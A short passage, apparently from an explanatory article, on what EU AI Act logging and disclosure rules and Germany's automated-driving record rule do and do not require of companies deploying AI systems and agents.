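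The law requires only parts of this. The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as safety components in the management of road traffic or electricity supply, to record events automatically. Organisations that use these systems must generally keep the logs for at least six months. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in 2025 to delay them by up to 16 months. The Act also requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. This duty applies only to informing people, so it doesn't require a buyer's agent to identify itself to a seller's agent.

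Since 2017, Germany has required cars with automated driving functions to record when control passes between the driver and the system. Such a record shows whether the driver or the system was in control at the roundabout, but not why the second car stopped. None of these rules requires a company to test its agents with its rivals' agents.
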